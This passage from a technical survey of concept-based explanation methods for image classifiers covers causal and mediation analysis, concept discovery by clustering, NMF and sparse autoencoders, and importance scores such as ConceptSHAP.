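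The outline and the feet came from the same layer, so it seems reasonable to compare them. Comparisons across layers are harder to interpret. The highest effect in each layer falls steadily from 0.175 in the deepest layer to 0.017 in the shallowest. An early map can influence the output only through later ones, and the Bayesian network records each of those only as "low" or "high", so some of the decline may be due to lost detail. The names are also judgements by eye, based on the map and on similar images. Erasing the feet from some photographs would have been a useful check, but Harradon and colleagues, who call their work an early investigation, did not report such a test.

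### Necessary and sufficient concepts

A single effect size doesn't distinguish "every image classified as a doctor shows a lab coat" from "everyone in a lab coat is classified as a doctor". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili define separate measures for these two relations and for their negative counterparts.

| Relation | What it claims | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Every image put in the class has the concept | In the class, without the concept |
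| Sufficient | Every image with the concept is put in the class | Has the concept, not in the class |
| Negative necessary | No image put in the class has the concept | In the class, with the concept |
| Negative sufficient | Every image without the concept is put in the class | Neither in the class nor with the concept |

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili split the network at a chosen layer and copy everything after it. They train the copy, starting from the original weights, to detect the concept instead of the class. For each image, the original outputs a class probability $T$ and the copy outputs a concept probability $C$, both computed from the same activations. They argue that if the copy can't learn the concept, the original can't have used it, because both have the same structure. This seems too strong, since the copy might also fail for lack of training examples.

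The next step is to run both classifiers on a set of unlabelled images and count counterexamples. For "necessary", a counterexample at threshold $t$ is an image with $T>t$ and $C<1-t$. Let $F$ be the number of these, $TP$ the number with $T>t$ and $C>1-t$, and $TN$ the number with $T<t$ and $C<1-t$. Then

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+F},\qquad R=\frac{TN}{TN+F},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score is the area under the $F_1$ curve from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. If the two outputs are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, $F_1$ equals $t$ and the area is 0.5. A score above 0.5 is evidence for the relation, and a score below 0.5 is evidence against it.

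To test this, they trained AlexNet, an early CNN, on photographs of dogs and cats with the correct word written on each. The "dog" caption scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". In a second network, trained with random captions, the caption had no tangible relation to the class. They also trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own pair of colours. The colours of the digit 1 scored 0.86 as necessary for the class "1" and 0.93 as negative necessary for the class "0".

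Despite the paper's title, the method compares two outputs across a set of images without making any intervention, so the score depends on what tends to occur together in that set. In the 100 invented street photographs from the discussion of confounding, cars usually appear with bicycles but have no effect on the "bicycle" score. With a perfect car detector and a threshold of 0.5, there are 45 photographs with both, 5 counterexamples and 45 with neither. $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 0.9, so "car" would look almost necessary for "bicycle". They would all be 0.5 if cars appeared in half the photographs with bicycles and half of those without. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili acknowledge that a systematic relation in the sample set will affect the scores.

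A well-chosen sample set can remove this problem. A comparison with TCAV used pictures of dogs and cats, each captioned either "dog" or "cat", so that half the captions were wrong. The network had seen only correct captions in training. The "cat" caption scored 0.96 as negative necessary for "dog", which is correct if the network had learned to use the captions. But the directional derivatives were positive for every image, which would mean that the "cat" caption supported the class "dog". This is good evidence that derivatives can mislead. The 0.96 score can reasonably count as causal here, but that is because the experimenters wrote the captions themselves, which is an intervention on the image.

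### Splitting an effect into paths

Mediation analysis, a technique from fields such as medicine and economics, asks how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate variable. A drug may prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. Blood pressure is then a mediator. The part of the effect that passes through it is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. With several mediators, the total effect splits into

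$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathrm{DE}+\sum_j \mathrm{IE}_j+\mathrm{IE}_\mu,$$

where $\mathrm{DE}$ is the direct effect, $\mathrm{IE}_j$ is the indirect effect through mediator $j$, and $\mathrm{IE}_\mu$ is whatever arises only when mediators change together.

For a CNN, the mediators can be internal variables that represent concepts. Suppose altering a photograph raises the logit for "cardinal" by 5. Giving only the "crest" variable its new value raises the logit by 2, and doing the same for only the "red plumage" variable raises it by 1. Changing everything except these two variables raises it by 1, which is the direct effect. The remaining 1 appears only when crest and plumage change together, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

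*Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) applied this to chest X-rays. The classifier was a CNN, DenseNet-121, and the images came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 473,000 X-rays with radiology reports. A program searched the reports for findings that radiologists had mentioned or ruled out, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. For each finding, a sparse logistic regression selected the few hidden units whose activations best predicted it. These units, written $V_k$ for finding $k$, served as the mediator.

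The treatment was an altered X-ray $x'$ that reversed the classifier's diagnosis. To measure the indirect effect, Singla and colleagues gave the concept units their values from the altered image and kept all other units $\bar V_k$ at their values from the original image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IE}_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Phi_2\big(V_k(x'),\,\bar V_k(x)\big)}{\Phi_2\big(V_k(x),\,\bar V_k(x)\big)}-1\right].$$

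$\Phi_2$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. For the direct effect, the two sets of units swap roles. A generative adversarial network produced the altered X-rays, so this method still needs an image generator. But the generator only has to reverse the diagnosis, which is easier than changing one finding and nothing else.

The total effects were 0.97 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 0.89 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.96 for edema. The altered images therefore changed the diagnosis as intended, but these numbers don't measure how much any finding contributed. The indirect effects, which Singla and colleagues present only as a chart, were largest in the third of the network's four blocks, and randomly chosen units had little effect. The highest-ranked findings also matched what clinicians associate with each diagnosis.

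It's less clear that mediation improved on simpler methods here. TCAV gave the same ten most important findings in a different order, though the order of the top three was almost the same. That agreement might mean both rankings are right, but both methods presumably used the same labels from the reports, so errors in those labels could affect both rankings. The indirect effects may also overlap, because a single hidden unit can belong to several findings.

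### A wrapper built for mediation analysis

The Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, makes mediation part of the training. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) freeze the weights of a trained network, the backbone, and replace its final step with a concept encoder and an attention head. The encoder turns the backbone's last hidden layer into one vector $M_j$ for each named concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how the concept appears in that input. The attention head $h$ then computes the output $\hat Y=h(M)$ using a weighted combination of the vectors.

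Because the head receives nothing but the concept vectors, the direct effect is zero by construction. A vector of length zero also adds nothing to the weighted combination, so "all concepts absent" is a usable starting point for measuring effects. (Setting one vector to zero does slightly change the weights of the others.)

Training uses labels $c_j$, which are 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 if not. One loss rewards correct outputs and another rewards correct concept predictions. Three more losses are meant to make the concepts behave like separate causes. Write $\Delta_j=h(\mathbf 0_{j\leftarrow M_j})-h(\mathbf 0)$ for the change in output when concept $j$ alone is switched on and all others stay at zero. The losses are

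$$\mathcal L_{\text{nec}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\big\|h(M_{j\leftarrow\tilde M_j})-\hat Y\big\|^2\Big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{suf}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big\|h(\mathbf 0)+\sum_{j:\,c_j=1}\Delta_j-Y\big\|^2\Big],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{ind}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big\|\hat Y-h(\mathbf 0)-\sum_j\Delta_j\big\|^2\Big].$$

- **Necessity** replaces the vector of an absent concept with $\tilde M_j$, a version in which the concept is present, and penalises any change in the output.
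- **Sufficiency** requires the separate contributions of the present concepts to add up to the correct output $Y$.
- **Independence** requires the contributions of all concepts to add up to the wrapper's own output, which pushes the interaction term $\mathrm{IE}_\mu$ towards zero.

An optional fourth loss prevents a few concepts from accounting for the whole effect. A generative model trained on the wrapper's concept vectors produces the replacement vectors $\tilde M_j$. CCW-Net therefore avoids generating images but still has to generate plausible concept vectors.

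The necessity loss is open to question. If a network uses crests to recognise cardinals, inserting a crest into its representation of a crestless bird should change the output. CaCE would include that change in the concept's effect, but the necessity loss trains the wrapper not to respond to the inserted crest.

Rountree and colleagues tested the losses on two control tasks. For one of these, driving a simulated racing car, the network had a CNN backbone. Their main measure was the share of the total effect carried by concepts labelled as present. In the racing task, this share was 89.8 ± 2.5% with the losses and 87.5 ± 4.9% without them, so the difference is not clear. When each concept had a vector of 16 numbers instead of a single number, both shares were lower but the gain was larger (75.3% with the losses and 63.5% without).

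They also added a placebo concept, which should have had no effect. In the racing task it accounted for 34.6% of the effect, more than the 25% it would have had under an equal split among the four concepts. In a version of the other task, flying an aircraft, the losses reduced the placebo's share from 98.2% to 28.2%.

### What 91.3% means for the birds

For image classification, Rountree and colleagues used CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, with the CNN Inception-v3 as the backbone. They used 112 attributes, such as "has yellow belly", and an average image had about seven of them. They set each attribute to absent in turn, recorded how much the output changed, and calculated each attribute's share of the summed changes. In CCW-Net, the attributes labelled as present accounted for 91.3% of the summed changes. In a concept bottleneck model, which also predicts concepts and then derives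 the class from them, they accounted for 41.6%.

Rountree and colleagues trained all their CUB-200 models without the three causal losses, so neither number measures the effect of those losses. The vectors also had only one component each. The comparison is meant to isolate the architecture, and CCW-Net has an advantage in it by design. Training pushes the vector of an absent attribute towards zero, so setting it to zero changes very little.

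The bottleneck model's 41.6% is also better than it looks. With about seven attributes present and 105 absent, the present ones would account for only about 6% if every attribute had the same effect. On average, a present attribute had roughly 11 times the effect of an absent one in the bottleneck model and roughly 160 times in CCW-Net. Part of the remaining gap may come from the weight on the concept-prediction loss, which was 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the bottleneck model. The lower weight may have left the bottleneck's absent attributes further from zero.

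The variables may also not represent what their names suggest. In this experiment, CUB-200's attribute labels were the same for every image of a species, so a wrapper that recognises a cardinal by any means can predict "has crest" without detecting the crest. Zeroing that variable would still change the output. The wrapper predicted the attributes with 99.6% accuracy, but the backbone's earlier fine-tuning had included about 80% of the test images, so accuracy on new photographs is probably lower.

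Finally, the estimated effects are effects on the wrapper's predictions, not necessarily the original network's, as Rountree and colleagues acknowledge. They also make no claim about how a change in the image would affect the output. The wrapper keeps most of Inception-v3 but replaces the part that turns its last hidden layer into a prediction. On CUB-200, the new part was trained on the correct species labels rather than the original network's predictions, so the wrapper and the original network may predict different species for the same bird. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem because it explains a black-box model through a second model trained to imitate it. If the original Inception-v3 relied on the water behind a duck, a wrapper whose attributes describe only the bird could not list water as a cause, and its attribute shares would still add up to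 100%.

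## Discovering concepts without labels

Methods that start from named concepts can miss a concept that nobody thought to test, such as the water behind a duck. They also need labelled images for every concept. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, point out that labelling costs the most when people have to mark every pixel, and that a labelled dataset covers only one domain, so labels for street scenes are of little use for explaining an X-ray classifier.

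Discovery methods don't need concept labels, but the analyst must still choose the images, the layer, how to divide up the images and usually the number of concepts. A poor choice can hide a concept the network relies on or produce a meaningless one.

### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method intended to discover concepts that people find meaningful, whose examples look alike, and that matter to the prediction. They applied ACE separately to each of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using Inception-V3 as the CNN.

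1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Divide each image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
3. Enlarge each segment to the size of image the network accepts, with grey around it.
4. Run the segments through the network and record their activations at a late layer called "mixed_8".
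5. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which places 25 centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
6. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few images.

Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE gives it a TCAV score.

Dropping clusters in the last step is meant to remove accidents. For example, many segments of the same grass in a single photograph of a police van can form a cluster, but grass is not a common feature of police vans. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images. It also stays if it has over 50 segments from more than a quarter of the images, or over 100 segments in total. (These counts presumably precede the trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 segments after it.)

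An image yields about 145 segments and a class about 7,250, but the procedure keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them, or about 14%. *CRAFT* raises concerns about this loss of information. It also objects that each segment can belong to only one cluster, so a segment with both striped fur and grass has to count as one or the other.

### Do people recognise ACE's concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two tests, each with 30 people. In one, participants saw six images per question and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. The difference is 0.3 of a question out of 15, so participants did about as well with ACE's concepts as with the hand-labelled ones.

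In the other test, participants saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class. They chose the ACE concept as the more meaningful group 95.6% of the time and then described it in one word. On average, about 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the answers were among the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Participants easily saw that the segments belonged together but agreed less about what the segments had in common, which is a problem for comparing two networks by the names of their concepts.

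In the results for basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. An analyst starting from a hand-picked list of concepts might have tested only the ball and the hoop, and missed the jerseys.

Since the ranking comes from TCAV, jerseys might still rank highly because of something that appears with them, such as the players' arms. However, a further experiment gives some evidence that the jerseys themselves matter. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. In 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. Jerseys seemed to be enough for the network to recognize some classes, including basketball.

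### When the segments are wrong

Enlarging the segments helps ACE group similar parts of different sizes. It put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice the size of the other. This can be a problem in industrial inspection, where size may be the only difference between a normal hole and a defect.

*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* reports a test of ACE on a VGG-16 CNN that detected cracks in concrete with 99.9% accuracy. The images had no other notable feature, so a good method should have found cracks and scored them highly. With 15 or 50 segments per image, ACE's top concepts showed cracks, but with 200 segments none of them did. Most of the crack concepts across these runs scored close to 0, which would mean that cracks made the network less likely to answer "cracked". This is implausible for such an accurate detector. The paper attributes these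 results to the segmentation, the grey padding and the resizing.

SPACE uses square patches instead. It keeps the patches that a heatmap marks as important and repeats each one like a tile until it fills the image, so no patch is resized. It found a single concept, cracks, with a score of 1.0. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tiling, because the heatmap had removed most of the plain concrete before clustering.

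Other poor choices are harder to spot. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores. The network may represent them separately, or 25 clusters may have been too many for that class. The layer matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues chose "mixed_8" as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at grouping colours and textures and later ones at grouping objects. An analyst who picks an early layer is therefore likely to get a list of textures, even if the network later combines them into wheels and windows.

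### Splitting activations into additive parts

Matrix factorisation allows one region of an image to contain several concepts in different amounts. The analyst arranges the activations in a table $A$, with one row per image region and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

$$A\approx UW,\qquad \min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\;\|A-UW\|_F^2 .$$

The expression on the right is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of $UW$. Each row of $W$ describes a concept by giving an amount for every channel, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one region contains. The analyst chooses the number of concepts. The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) because neither $U$ nor $W$ may contain negative numbers. It requires non-negative activations, which most CNNs produce because they set negative values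 to zero.

Here is a toy case with three regions, three channels and two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\\4&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose we look at the images and name the first row of $W$ "stripes" and the second "grass". The third region contains two units of stripes and one of grass, since 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). K-means would have to assign it to one cluster or the other. Concepts can only add to each other in this factorization, so no region can be "grass minus stripes".

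The units are arbitrary, because doubling the "stripes" row of $W$ and halving the "stripes" column of $U$ leaves the product the same. The 2 in the third region means that "stripes" is twice as strong there as in the first region, but we can't compare it with a "stripes" score from another network. With real activations, the product only approximates $A$.

### ICE and the number of concepts

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies NMF to the last convolutional layer of a CNN. Its method, ICE, takes one row of $A$ from each position in the layer's grid of activations, without cutting up the image. In ResNet-50, the grid has 7 × 7 positions for an image of the usual size, so 50 images would give 2,450 rows.

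The method is called "invertible" because $UW$ has the same shape as the original activations, so the analyst can substitute it for them, run the rest of the network and check whether the prediction stays the same. ACE has no equivalent step because it discards most of its segments.

This gives the analyst a way to choose the number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 per class and compared NMF with k-means clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variation as possible. With more concepts, the predictions came closer to the originals. PCA was the most accurate, NMF was slightly less accurate, and clustering was the least accurate. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the activations with their NMF or PCA approximations lowered the network's accuracy by 2–5%.

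Accurate reconstruction did not make the concepts easier to understand. In a study with 157 people, participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it matched. Guessing would give 20%. These were the average scores:

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
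| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA did worst for all three networks, although it preserved the predictions best. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because PCA's directions can point towards negative values, which have no clear meaning in a CNN whose activations are never negative. NMF's advantage over clustering is less certain, because it was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The absolute figures are also somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%.

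If there are too few concepts, predictions will change when $UW$ replaces the activations. Raising the number makes NMF recalculate every concept, whereas PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another. The 10 concepts one analyst gets from NMF may therefore not be among the 15 another gets from the same layer of the same network.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

*CRAFT* also uses NMF but starts from crops of the images. Many networks train on cropped images, so they should handle crops better than segments surrounded by grey. For a CNN, *CRAFT* averages each crop's activations over all positions, which gives one row of $A$ per crop. It selects images by the class the network predicted, so they include images the network misclassified. This makes sense if the aim is to explain the network rather than the human labels. To analyse a new image, *CRAFT* keeps $W$ fixed and solves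 only for the new row of $U$.

Its main addition is recursion, which makes the result depend less on the choice of layer. A late layer may merge things that an earlier layer kept apart, so the resulting concept looks mixed. For example, the crops for one concept might show both wheels and headlights. The method takes the 10% of crops with the highest values for that concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. If that layer represents wheels and headlights differently, they can come out as two sub-concepts. In experiments with people, the sub-concepts were more coherent than the concept they came from. The analyst still has to decide which concepts to split and how far back to go.

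*CRAFT* criticises ICE for finding concepts tied to a position in the image, so that grass at the top and grass at the bottom count as different concepts. This seems inconsistent with the description of ICE, which puts the activations from all positions into one table without recording where each row came from. The activations themselves may carry some information about position, but the factorisation doesn't add any.

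### Concepts with more than one dimension

A single direction can represent how much of something is present, but a concept may vary in several ways. Car windows, for instance, differ in shape, tint and viewing angle. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions.

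MCD finds the subspaces in two steps. The first, sparse subspace clustering, writes each activation vector as a combination of as few other vectors as possible. Vectors in the same subspace can be written as combinations of one another, so they end up in the same cluster even if they are far apart. K-means would probably separate them, because it clusters by distance alone. In the second step, PCA finds the main directions within each cluster, and a standard rule estimates how many to keep. The directions at right angles to all the concepts form a leftover subspace.

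The number of concepts follows from a target for completeness. In many CNNs, the last layer computes the logit of a class from the averaged activations with a single list of weights, $w$. If $w^\perp$ is the part of $w$ in the leftover subspace, the completeness is

$$\eta = 1-\frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2}.$$

If $w$ has length 5 and $w^\perp$ has length 3, the completeness is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts for each class so that $\eta$ reached 0.5. This target is still arbitrary, but it relates to the network, unlike an arbitrary number of concepts. $\eta$ depends only on the weights, and an image's activations may lie mostly in the leftover subspace, so a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that the concepts explain half of every prediction.

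For a ResNet-50 and the class "police van", MCD found concepts that appeared to be windows with the van's markings, markings alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The leftover subspace mainly covered the background.

Vielhaben and colleagues also tested PCA and a version of MCD that forces the subspaces to be at right angles. Both effectively found one relevant concept per class. Once that concept was removed from the images, removing the others hardly lowered the accuracy further. This is probably because the parts of a dog share much of their activations. If the concepts have to be at right angles, the first one captures everything the parts share. An analyst who sees one concept covering the whole animal should therefore check whether the method imposed this constraint.

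### Segments that people recognise

MCD works with a coarse grid of positions, so its concepts appear in the image as blocks that often cut across objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduces a version called HU-MCD, which goes back to segments. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects and their parts, and keeps outlines that cover at least 1% of the image. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image.

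To avoid the grey padding, HU-MCD passes the outline through the CNN together with the image. After each layer, it removes values that depend only on pixels outside the outline. The first convolution still uses a narrow band of pixels around the segment, because removing them would blur the edge of something like a tyre. HU-MCD slightly shrinks the outline of segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, because a segment of background would otherwise reveal the shape of the missing object.

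In a study, 41 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class, though they could choose up to three or none.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |

MCD's concepts were recognisable about half the time but hard to tell apart, because many concepts for the same class looked alike. ACE's 42.9% is far below the 99% that Ghorbani and colleagues reported, but the two figures come from different tasks. To pick the odd image out of six, people only need the other five to look alike. To match a region to a concept, they must also be able to tell the class's concepts apart, which is difficult when there are duplicates such as the three kinds of ocean.

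HU-MCD divides images using SAM, which learned from outlines that people had drawn or checked and so tends to divide an image the way a person would. A CNN may divide it differently. If a network relies on a texture that runs across several objects, HU-MCD may split the texture among those objects and produce concepts that are easy to name but don't match the network's own. In a sense, the method also still depends on labels, since people supplied them when SAM was trained. Still, HU-MCD found some unexpected concepts, such as human hands in photographs of tailed frogs.

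### Sparse autoencoders

Sparsity can also help find concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues observe that a patch of a red car matches the concepts "car" and "red" but not "plane", "sky" or "white". If every direction stood for a nameable concept, only a few directions would be active at any position. They therefore rotate the axes of a CNN's activation space until few directions are active at a time. The directions must be at right angles to each other, so there can be no more of them than channels.

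According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has channels by assigning them to overlapping combinations of channels. This would explain why some channels respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows for the extra concepts by using a dictionary with more entries than there are channels. It turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be nonzero (*Position*, 2025).

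For the activations $x$ at one position, a common version computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the concept dictionary, and $z_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises concept activations. Without the second term, a large dictionary could copy the input without separating any concepts.

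Consider a layer with two channels and a dictionary of three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for red and (0.71, 0.71) for red stripes. The activations (1, 1) can be written as one unit of stripes plus one unit of red, with a penalty of 2λ, or as 1.41 units of red stripes, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, so training favours the single entry. If red and stripes usually occur together in the images, the dictionary may therefore contain "red stripes" and no separate entry for stripes.

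When two patterns occur separately, the penalty tends to split them into different concepts. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined a channel in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) that responds to curves in two very different orientations. An SAE split it mainly into one concept for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ, which weakened the double-curve concept and strengthened the single-curve ones. The SAEs also found curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covered. Gorton calls this a very early report and presents chosen examples, not a systematic survey.

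### Settings for an SAE

The analyst must choose the layer, the size of the dictionary and the degree of sparsity. Instead of tuning λ, the analyst can keep the $k$ largest values of $z$ and set the rest to zero. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) does this for five later layers of the same CNN, with $k=32$ and a dictionary 16 times the number of channels. For a layer with 512 channels, this gives 8,192 concepts, of which at most 32 are active at a position.

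A common sign of a bad setting is many dead concepts, which are rarely or never active. Bozoukov reports that up to 90% of a dictionary can be dead in a basic SAE. To avoid this, he used the fixed $k$ and the same weights for the encoder and decoder. Concepts such as Gorton's double curve may remain mixed if λ is too small, while too large a value worsens the reconstruction and may remove weak but relevant concepts.

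The choice of training activations also affects what the dictionary represents. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce weak activations, so Bozoukov used only the ten strongest positions in each image. Gorton also sampled strong activations more often. This saves computing time, but the dictionary may then represent backgrounds poorly, which would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a network recognises zebras by the savannah.

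*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that clustering, PCA, NMF and SAEs all rebuild a table of activations from a dictionary, under different restrictions. It compares SAEs with variants of NMF on ConvNeXt, a CNN, and on three vision transformers. With the same small number of active concepts, the SAEs rebuilt the activations more accurately. This doesn't show that people would understand the concepts better, as Zhang and colleagues' PCA results make clear. The paper also found that training the same SAE twice can produce noticeably different dictionaries, which makes it harder to compare networks. Some comparison methods train one dictionary on several networks at once.

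Much of the recent work on images uses vision transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, trains SAEs on the activations of individual image patches in a transformer. The method also works on CNNs such as InceptionV1, but findings about concept quality in transformers may not apply to them.

Large dictionaries also make naming concepts a problem again. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives dictionary sizes from twice to over 100 times the number of activations, which can mean more than 100,000 concepts. People can't inspect the images for all of them, so researchers usually ask a language model to suggest what each concept's strongest examples have in common. Checking those names requires images whose concepts are known. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with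 Concept Annotations* (2026) points to one realistic test set, in which bird pictures differ in a single controlled attribute, but it was designed for concept bottleneck models rather than SAEs.

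## Scoring how much each discovered concept matters

A concept can be common in a class's images without affecting the prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. Grass may account for a good part of the activations, so a discovery method will find it, but the network may recognise the dog just as well without it.

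Fel and colleagues treat finding concepts and scoring them as separate steps. An analyst can take the concepts from clustering, NMF or an SAE and then choose among nine importance scores, most of them borrowed from work on heatmaps. Ghorbani and colleagues also say that ACE could use a score other than TCAV. The choice of score matters because two correctly computed scores can differ greatly for the same concept in the same image.

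### Removing a concept and adding it

Suppose a network recognises police vans by two concepts, wheels ($a$) and a police logo ($b$). The class score is 0.9 with both concepts, 0.8 with either alone and 0.1 with neither. Removing the wheels while the logo stays lowers the score by only 0.1, because the logo is nearly enough by itself. Adding the wheels when neither concept is present raises it by 0.7. The two changes are the same for the logo.

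With discovered concepts, the analyst makes these changes in the rebuilt activations. As in NMF, $u$ lists how much of each concept an image contains, and each row $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction of one concept, so $uW$ approximates the activations. If $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the class score, then

$$\text{Removal}_i=h(uW)-h(u_{-i}W),\qquad \text{Addition}_i=h(u_iW_i)-h(0),$$

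where $u_{-i}$ is $u$ with its $i$-th entry set to zero. Papers usually call these scores occlusion and insertion.

Adding both concepts to an input that has neither raises the class score by 0.8. The two removal scores add up to 0.2 and the two addition scores to 1.4, so neither kind of score can serve as a concept's share of the prediction.

### Shapley values and completeness

The Shapley value, from game theory, does divide the whole 0.8. It averages a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added. If the wheels come first, they add 0.7, and if they come second, they add 0.1. Their average contribution is 0.4, and so is the logo's.

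Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this idea to a whole set of images. They first define the completeness of a set of concepts $C$, which measures how much of the network's accuracy is recoverable from those concepts alone:

$$\eta(C)=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}\big(g(v_C(x))\big)\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r}.$$

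Here $v_C(x)$ records how closely each part of image $x$ matches each concept, with weak matches set to zero. The function $g$ turns these numbers back into activations, which the rest of the network $h$ classifies, and $\sup_g$ means that the best possible $g$ counts. In practice, $g$ is a small neural network that Yeh and colleagues train for this purpose. The denominator uses the accuracy of the full network $f$, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. (The completeness that Vielhaben and colleagues compute from a network's weights is a different quantity.)

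ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value of each concept's contribution to completeness. With $m$ concepts in total, concept $i$ gets

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

If the police-van numbers were accuracies, with 0.9 for the full network and 0.1 for guessing, completeness would be 1 for both concepts together and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for either alone. Each concept would then score (0.875 + 0.125)/2 = 0.5.

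Four requirements single out this formula:

- The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Interchangeable concepts get equal scores.
- A concept that never changes the completeness gets zero.
- The score for a weighted sum of completeness measures is the same weighted sum of the separate scores.

The last requirement lets an analyst compute a score for each class and average them into an overall score.

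Yeh and colleagues also describe a network whose concepts are useful only together. In the simplest version, the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept appears independently in half the images. Knowing about only one concept is no better than guessing, so each has a completeness of 0 alone, while the pair has a completeness of 1. Adding either concept first raises completeness by 0 and adding it second raises it by 1, so each has a ConceptSHAP of 0.5. The wheels and the logo also had 0.5 each, even though either could replace the other. Telling the two cases apart requires the separate contributions as well as their average.

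Yeh and colleagues studied Inception-V3, a CNN that classified photographs of 50 animal species with 90% accuracy. They trained 70 concepts to be as complete as possible and had 53 left after deleting near-duplicates. A grass concept scored as important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. With 53 concepts, the exact formula for each concept's score has about 4.5 million billion terms, so any practical score of this kind is an estimate.

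### Sobol indices

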